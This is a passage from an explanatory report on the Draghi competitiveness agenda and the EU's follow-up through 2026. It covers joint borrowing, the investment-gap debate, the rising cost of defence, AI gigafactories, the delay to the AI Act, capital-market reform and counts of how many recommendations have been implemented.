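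Draghi also wanted to revive securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells them to investors. A bank that lends to small manufacturers must hold capital in case some of them default. If it sells the loans, it can use that capital to lend again. Annual issuance was 0.3% of GDP in the EU in 2022 and 4% in the US. Draghi proposed lower capital requirements for the safer bundles, a common platform and perhaps public guarantees against the first losses. He acknowledged that loose regulation of such markets had helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis. Securitisation would mostly help companies that can already get loans, so it would do more for small manufacturers than for AI developers.

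Draghi wanted the European Investment Bank (EIB), which he thought too cautious, to finance riskier companies. He proposed a separate arm for buying shares and a larger EU guarantee for the bank's investments. If the guarantee covers, for example, the first €20 million of losses on a €100 million fund, private investors may put in money they would otherwise withhold. The public then bears much of the loss when companies fail, so the terms on which it shares in the gains from successful ones are very important.

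These measures would make investment cheaper, but the estimated fall of 2.5 points suggests they could not fund the programme alone. Governments have also discussed most of them for years. In *What Investment Gap?*, Gros, Mengel and Presidente blame national politicians who prefer a local capital market because it gives them influence.

### Joint borrowing and its opponents

Draghi's most controversial proposal was for the EU to issue common debt regularly. Lenders usually price a company's bonds by taking the interest rate on very safe debt and adding a premium for risk. American investors use the rate on US government bonds, while Europe has many national bonds with different rates. A large supply of EU bonds would serve as a common safe asset, giving lenders in every member state the same starting rate. Banks and clearing houses could also accept the bonds as collateral anywhere in the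 EU, and the size of the market would attract foreign investors, which should lower borrowing costs.

The precedent for joint borrowing is NextGenerationEU, the recovery programme that governments agreed during the pandemic in 2020. It allowed the EU to borrow about €807 billion and repay it by 2058. Repayments start in 2028 at around €30 billion a year. Governments had intended to use new EU revenues to repay the debt that funded grants, but they had not agreed on any such revenues when Draghi wrote. Without them, governments would have to pay more into the EU budget or cut its programmes. Supporters of joint debt can cite the EU's success in borrowing, though opponents can object that it borrowed before settling who would pay.

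Draghi wanted common debt to fund only specific joint projects, such as breakthrough research, infrastructure for AI, electricity grids and defence. Stronger fiscal rules would also have to put national debts on a more sustainable path as common debt grew. He did not say how much the EU should borrow. Borrowing project by project would make it harder to create a safe asset, because investors want a large and predictable supply of bonds and this approach produces a smaller and less regular one. Draghi also said that more public debt might be necessary if governments did not fully carry out his strategy and productivity stayed weak. A sceptical government could take this to mean that it would pay more if other countries failed to reform.

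Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, rejected common borrowing on the day the report was launched. Invezz's *Draghi calls for €800 billion in annual EU investments to remain competitive* (2024) expected the Netherlands to resist too, but this was a journalist's prediction, not a Dutch government statement. The Goldman Sachs economist Filippo Taddei told Euronews (2024) that the EU was unlikely to find the money unless supporters of European integration gained strong parliamentary backing in Germany and France.

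Germany had reason to object to common debt, because contributions to the EU budget depend largely on national income and the largest economy would pay the largest share of any debt repaid from it. Tordoir, Berg and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Draghi's plan to rescue the European economy* that Germany would be a major beneficiary, because its industry was stagnating and needed a European growth plan. They think some common debt may be unavoidable, since many national budgets are stretched and attempts to reform the EU budget have repeatedly failed. Their case is reasonable, but Germany would have to commit to repayments without being sure of the gain.

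In The Parliament's *Unpacking the Draghi report*, Niclas Poitiers of Bruegel called the question of common debt something of a distraction. For AI he is at least partly right, because common company rules and consistent enforcement of the GDPR need political agreement but hardly any borrowing.

### More investment or different investment

Gros and his co-authors, writing before the report came out, disputed that Europe invests too little. The EU invests a larger share of its GDP than the US, and is far behind only in investment in research, software and information technology. They estimated the return on investment by dividing economic growth by the share of GDP invested, and got an average of 6% for the EU and 9% for the US. They expected more spending of the usual kind to bring similarly poor returns.

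Their figure also casts doubt on the Commission's simulation. An extra 5% of GDP invested each year for ten years adds up to half a year's GDP. At a 6% return, this would raise output by about 3%, half of what the Commission projected. The comparison is rough, because much ordinary investment replaces worn-out equipment, whereas Draghi's programme would mostly add to what exists. Still, to produce the simulated gain, the new investment would have to earn a considerably higher return than Europe's investment has earned on average.

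Gros and colleagues also reject the common complaint that Europe wastes the roughly €300 billion a year it invests abroad. If the return at home is three percentage points lower, bringing one year's €300 billion back would cost Europeans €9 billion a year in income. This assumes they earn the average return on American investment, which holders of US government bonds do not. Even so, forcing savings to stay in Europe would do little good if European companies had no better use for them.

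In *How large is the investment gap in the EU*, Buti, Messori and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but defend the size of Draghi's estimate. Their data for 2016 to 2019 show where the difference lies.

| Investment, % of GDP, 2016–2019 | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Traditional technologies, such as vehicles and machinery | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Innovative technologies, such as software and research | 4.6 | 8.3 |
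| Total | 22.9 | 22.6 |

Europe would need far less than €800 billion if it could move money from old industries to new ones, but Buti and colleagues doubt that it can do so quickly. A car maker's existing factories stay profitable until a new technology proves itself, so some investors keep funding them while others invest in the replacement. Because both kinds of investment continue for some years, the total has to rise. The Nordic countries invest 7.0% of GDP in innovative technologies, compared with 5.0% in a group of countries including Germany and France, and they also invest slightly more in traditional ones.

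Buti and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because they do not control for other differences between countries. The Nordic countries may simply have richer opportunities of both kinds. One of the four authors works at the EIB, which would gain a larger role under Draghi's plan. But their argument about timing is plausible, and Gros offers no quick way to make car makers' shareholders fund software instead.

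The table also suggests that Draghi's estimate is too small for the gap that both sides consider most important. The shortfall in innovative investment is 3.7% of GDP, or around €630 billion a year at the EU's 2023 GDP. Draghi's total includes at most €300 billion for digital technology and innovation. Even if Europe raised the full amount and spent it as planned, it would close less than half of that gap.

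### How defence raised the bill

In July 2025 ECB economists updated their figures in *Time to be strategic* (Bouabdallah, Dorrucci and colleagues, 2025), which puts the EU's additional needs for the green transition, digital technology and defence at almost €1,200 billion a year on average from 2025 to 2031. The main reason for the increase was that NATO members agreed at their June 2025 summit to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. That target includes 3.5% of GDP for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks.

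Defence needs have raised both the total investment required and the share governments have to pay. Governments have historically supplied 24% of green investment and 15% of digital investment, but almost all defence spending. The new NATO target alone requires about €320 billion a year in additional public money. As a result, the public share of the total rose from 24% to 43%, or about €510 billion a year.

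Draghi used these numbers in a September 2025 speech in Brussels, which appears in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). His figure of "an extra €510 billion a year" is the whole public requirement, but it is easy to mistake for the increase since 2024 because he gave it right after describing the rise in the public share. The earlier estimate already implied about €190 billion of public money, so the increase was roughly €320 billion. He also attributed the estimate to the ECB, although Bouabdallah and colleagues published it on the bank's blog as their own view.

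They calculated that governments and the EU could find up to €404 billion of the €510 billion with existing means. About €30 billion would come from countries with healthy finances, up to €180 billion from flexibility in the EU's fiscal rules, and more than €190 billion from existing EU funds, approved borrowing and the EIB. That would leave a gap of at least €106 billion a year, which they proposed to close with measures including changes to national budgets, a reformed EU budget and joint debt.

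The €106 billion shortfall is a better guide to what the dispute over joint borrowing is about than the headline figures. It is less than a tenth of the €1,200 billion and somewhat below the average yearly size of NextGenerationEU over 2021 to 2026. But the calculation is optimistic. It assumes, for example, that countries would devote half of their spare budget capacity to these purposes. It also counts extra military borrowing that governments will later have to offset with tighter budgets.

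Defence budgets are rising more slowly than the new target implies. The European Defence Agency expects EU members to spend €454 billion in 2026, up €36 billion from 2025, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). The same article cites a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that military spending can crowd out private activity and force governments to raise taxes or cut other programmes. Those cuts could include public money for AI research and computing. Some of the military money could also reach European technology companies, and Bouabdallah and colleagues see joint procurement as a way to guarantee them customers. But countries now place around two thirds of their defence orders at home, so a young defence company faces the same divided market as any other start-up.

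## What the EU has carried out, from late 2024 to December 2026

Von der Leyen had promised several of the measures in Draghi's report before it appeared. Her political guidelines of July 2024, the programme for her second term, included supercomputer access for AI start-ups, a strategy for AI in industry, optional EU-wide company rules and a competitiveness fund. The EU might therefore have done some of what follows without the report.

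In November 2024 EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution" to reduce the burden of rules on companies. The Commission followed in January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, its economic programme for the next five years. *One year after Draghi’s wake-up call* (2025), by the Austrian business chamber WKO, lists the Compass's aims as closing the innovation gap, cutting red tape, removing barriers in the Single Market, reducing one-sided dependencies, decarbonising and deepening capital markets. The Compass has no legal force, so much of it needed separate laws.

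Competitiveness has since come first among the Commission's priorities in announcements, proposals and adopted texts, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). In April 2026 the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, signed a roadmap called "One Europe, One Market". Vasques reports in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* that the roadmap set the end of 2026 as the deadline for approving the main reforms, including those on capital markets and company law.

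### Public computers and gigafactories

The first computing measures built on EuroHPC, which Draghi had wanted to expand and open to companies. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres with capacity and technical staff for AI developers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that every working EuroHPC supercomputer was on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest. It names only one in the top ten, Germany's JUPITER, whereas Draghi cited three in 2024. A second machine of JUPITER's class is due in 2027. The list is a poor guide to AI capacity, because it uses a scientific benchmark and many companies don't enter their machines.

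AI gigafactories are meant to be much larger. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Seven months later Draghi cited plans for at least five sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU opened the competition to build them only on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). No gigafactory was running by December.

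The AI gigafactory competition covers up to seven sites. The EU and member states hope to provide over €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed when the competition opened, and that the chips would still be American.

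The €30 billion divided equally among the seven sites is about €4.3 billion each. A site's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at the price of roughly $30,000 each implied by Bruegel's 2024 calculation, so the budget is plausible. The seven sites would together have around 700,000 chips, slightly more than Meta reportedly had in 2024. That is a large increase for European researchers and start-ups, but it won't bring Europe level with the United States, which is on course to spend about five times as much as Europe on data centres by 2030. Draghi made that comparison in Aachen in May 2026, in his *Speech at the ceremony to award the International Charlemagne Prize*.

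In April 2025 the Commission also promised a Cloud and AI Development Act. Draghi had wanted this law to contain most of his AI policy, including pooled industrial data and supervised experiments. The Commission presented it mainly as a way to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

In October 2025, the Commission published its Apply AI strategy, with about €1 billion for AI in particular industries. According to CaixaBank Research's *How far has the EU progressed on the Competitiveness Compass?*, the strategy funds pilot projects and support for small companies, and gives them access to the AI factories. Draghi had called the strategy a "key test" a few weeks before. He said European companies held more than half the world market in industrial automation, but only around 10% of manufacturers had used AI in the previous year.

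Such low use is also a problem for the gigafactories. Private investors are supposed to supply two thirds of the money, and they need paying customers, but a manufacturer that hasn't yet worked out how to use AI will not rent thousands of chips.

### The delay to the AI Act

Draghi made his criticism of the AI Act more specific in September 2025, in the Brussels speech that Groupe d'études géopolitiques published. He said the first rules, including the bans on certain uses, had caused no major complications. He wanted to pause the next stage, which covers high-risk uses in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, until its drawbacks were clearer. He also asked for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with American ones.

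Two months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. National governments gave it final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Draghi had asked for an open-ended pause. The fixed dates give companies more certainty, but they also commit the EU to applying the duties whether or not it has learned more about the drawbacks by then.

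Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows official European standards, so without them a maker of medical software has to work out what the law requires. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards for high-risk systems only in October 2026, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025). If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same problem in December 2027.

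The law also made some lasting changes. It exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the Commission add any AI requirements under the machinery rules instead. It also creates a way to limit the Act where other product laws, such as those on medical devices, already contain similar requirements. Both changes help the makers of industrial AI, whom Draghi most wanted to support. But the law gives member states until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, the supervised trials he had hoped to harmonise. Since 2 December 2026, it has also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

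The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Her criticism is convincing for stand-alone systems, which will face most of the same duties 16 months later, but less so for machinery. The June law also left the GDPR unchanged. The Commission had put its proposals on other digital laws in a second bill, and the negotiators gave priority to the AI deadlines.

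### Company law and capital markets

In September 2025 Draghi expected the first step towards a 28th regime to be little more than a digital identity for companies, because support from member states was uncertain. The Commission's EU Inc. proposal of March 2026 goes further and would create a harmonised company form. According to a legal analysis cited in Colliander's *Två år efter Draghirapporten* (2026), it is still not the self-contained set of rules Draghi had asked for. Companies that chose the new form would still be subject to national law on anything it does not cover.

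In September 2026 the proposal was still with the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Negotiators hoped for a political agreement by the end of the year, and the main rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect. Even on that schedule, companies could not use most of the law before the end of 2027. Until then, they face 27 legal systems and more than 60 company forms, according to a Commission count cited by Xinhua.

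In March 2025 the Commission renamed the Capital Markets Union as the Savings and Investments Union and split the work into several laws. In June it proposed easier rules for securitisation, the sale of bundled loans to investors. Parliament's economic committee took almost a year to agree on its position. Negotiators met for the second time on 7 July 2026 and planned another round for 29 September. Ireland chairs the Council until the end of December and wanted to finish the law before then.

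Draghi's proposal for a single securities supervisor is less advanced. In December 2025 the Commission presented a package that would give ESMA more supervisory powers, including over crypto companies, which national authorities now supervise. The package was still under negotiation in September 2026, and according to Colliander the EU had not finished harmonising insolvency law either. A Portuguese pension fund considering investing in a Finnish start-up therefore faced much the same legal uncertainty as when Draghi wrote his report.

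According to *The Draghi report, two years on*, a Bank of Spain analysis by Díez Catalán, none of Draghi's proposals on finance and competition requires new public investment. These delays are therefore hard to blame on a lack of public money. A more likely cause is resistance from national authorities and trading platforms, which Draghi had expected. The gap in capital for young companies remains large. ECB research from August 2026, cited by Xinhua, put US venture capital funds at about €930 billion and the EU's at €150 billion.

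### The next budget and joint debt

In July 2025 the Commission proposed an EU budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. About €409 billion of this would go to a European Competitiveness Fund and the research programme Horizon Europe combined. This answers Draghi's request for more common spending on technology, but the fund also covers defence, space, health and clean industry. Governments have to approve the budget unanimously and Parliament has to consent, and none of the money can be paid out before 2028.

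The €409 billion, some of which continues existing programmes, comes to around €58 billion a year over seven years. That is little more than a tenth of the €510 billion in extra public money that Draghi cited as Europe's yearly need. He welcomed the planned increase in Horizon Europe to €175 billion, but warned that it would not be enough for breakthrough research unless the EU concentrated it in a few large programmes. He suggested having expert managers choose projects and back risky ideas, as they do at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

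The EU has borrowed jointly since the report, mainly for security. In May 2025 governments created SAFE, under which the EU can borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states to buy weapons. In December 2025 leaders agreed to borrow another €90 billion to lend to Ukraine. Countries that take SAFE loans get cheaper credit but must repay it themselves, so taxpayers in one country don't pay for another's weapons. That makes SAFE easier to accept than NextGenerationEU, which also paid out grants. This arrangement doesn't solve the problem of financing a shared research programme, which earns no direct income and belongs to no single country.

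Draghi's emphasis also changed. In September 2025 he said that once countries had concentrated their efforts, the logical next step was common debt for common projects, issued by the whole EU or a smaller group of countries. In his later Aachen speech, he argued that the more Europe reformed, the less it would need debt of any kind. The two positions are compatible, and he had also made the second point in 2025, but the Aachen speech is easier for a German government to agree with.

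### Counting the recommendations

The best-known measure of progress comes from the European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank that compares 383 recommendations in the report with what the EU has done. Press accounts in 2024 put the number of recommendations at about 170, and Díez Catalán works with 176. The totals seem to differ because EPIC counts detailed recommendations and the others count general ones. A study by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne found 177 general recommendations in Part B, with 390 detailed ones beneath them.

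EPIC classifies each recommendation as fully implemented, partly implemented, in progress or not implemented. A recommendation is in progress if it has political backing but no binding rule or working instrument is yet in force. A bill that Parliament is still debating therefore does not count as implemented.

| EPIC index | Fully implemented | Fully or partly implemented |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 11.2% | 31.4% |
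| January 2026 | 15.1% | 38.9% |
| July 2026 | 15.7% | 41.3% |

The first figure represents 43 recommendations and the last about 60. The EU completed only about two more in the first half of 2026. At that rate the rest would take around seventy years, but the EU tends to pass laws in batches. Institut Montaigne found that more than half of the recommendations were in formal negotiation in the second quarter of 2026, so the index could rise quickly if the autumn's talks succeeded. Arab News' *EU yet to fully commit to Draghi's landmark report* reported that the first audit found no action on over 22% of the recommendations. That share had fallen to about 16% by July 2026.

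Other counts are higher or lower depending on how they treat unfinished work. Institut Montaigne's count, which covers measures taken up to May 2026, was 30%. It included national measures, compared each action with the original recommendation and gave more weight to complex ones. The Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), a technology group, put the figure at 26% in September, but found that the EU had fully carried out none of thirty key policies. If EPIC's index counted each partly implemented item as half, its July score would be 28.5%, between the other two. The three groups' assessments of what has happened are therefore closer than their headline figures.

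Progress varies widely by subject. Colliander reports that EPIC's figure for digital technology was 6.4%, and that only one of 83 energy measures was complete. In defence, Díez Catalán finds that the share of measures fully or partly implemented rose from 22% to 53% in ten months. Colliander, also citing EPIC, gives a rise from 14.3% to 78.6%, and the two may differ because they group the measures differently. Both show a sharp acceleration in a field that analysts in 2024 judged the hardest to reform. Díez Catalán attributes the acceleration to doubts about American protection, and thinks digital policy has lacked the same urgency.

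In *The 11% that shook Brussels*, EPIC's director, Nestoras (2025), replies to several objections to the index. He accepts that expert coding involves judgement, but says that EPIC uses common rules and peer review and publishes its data. He answers the complaint that all recommendations count equally by saying that the index is a map for debating priorities and does not set them. Equal weighting is reasonable for a map, but people quote the index as a grade. A small change to reporting forms can add as much to the total as creating a single European securities supervisor, although the supervisor would matter far more to a start-up looking for capital.

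The index also measures what institutions do rather than the results, which come later. An EU company form will count as implemented once its rules apply, even if founders don't use it. A gigafactory programme can count as a working instrument before anyone has trained a model in a gigafactory. AI adoption in Europe rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 with little help from the measures Draghi proposed, and the index would not include that rise.

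### Deregulation before investment

The EU amended the AI Act within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, while the gigafactory competition took almost eighteen months to open. Since February 2025 the Commission has presented ten omnibus packages to simplify laws on subjects from sustainability to food safety. Critics object that simplification is the cheaper and less important half of Draghi's programme. For example, the Brussels think tank CEPS argues that simplification alone is not enough, because market fragmentation and a lack of scale are more fundamental barriers.

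The objection is right about the order of events, but money explains only part of that order. Capital market reform has also moved slowly, though it needs no public investment either. Postponing an obligation on companies lets every government claim to have helped them, whereas a single supervisor takes powers away from national authorities. The EU seems to have acted first where the fewest governments had to give something up. The main exception is defence, where Russia and uncertainty about NATO forced governments to act.

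The Commission replies that its programme follows Draghi closely, and that 90% of the flagship initiatives in the Competitiveness Compass draw directly on his most urgent recommendations. That figure measures how far the Commission's plans draw on his report, not how much of the report the EU has carried out, so both 90% and 15.7% can be correct. The Commission's online tracker, *Prosperity and competitiveness*, covers strategies and action plans as well as laws, but only the laws bind member states.

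The Commission also depends on others to finish the work. It proposed the securitisation changes within nine months of Draghi's report, and Parliament and national governments have had them since. The Irish Times' *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to 'complacency', warns Mario Draghi* (2025) reports that von der Leyen also called on her own competition chief at the September 2025 conference to publish new merger guidelines sooner, saying it was "time to deliver".

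Draghi praised the Commission's programme as ambitious at that conference, but he said Europe was in a "harder place" than a year earlier and called its excuses for slowness complacency. He wanted results within months, with firm dates. In Aachen in May 2026, he said that the leaders had enough ambition but that committees "dilute and delay" agreements until they no longer resemble what anyone intended. He thought the result could be so inadequate that it was worse than doing nothing.

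Draghi's remedy was "pragmatic federalism", in which willing countries go ahead together in particular fields, each with the approval of its voters. For example, a few countries with large pension funds could agree on common rules for investing in start-ups without waiting for all 27 members. That would be faster, but companies would face different rules inside and outside the group, so the fragmentation he blames for Europe's lag could persist.

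In August 2026, Draghi and Patrick Collison, a founder of the American-Irish payments company Stripe, launched the Rhine Group, which brings together business leaders, academics and policymakers to discuss how to revive European growth. Its executive director, the economist Luis Garicano, said at the launch that the reform agenda had stalled.
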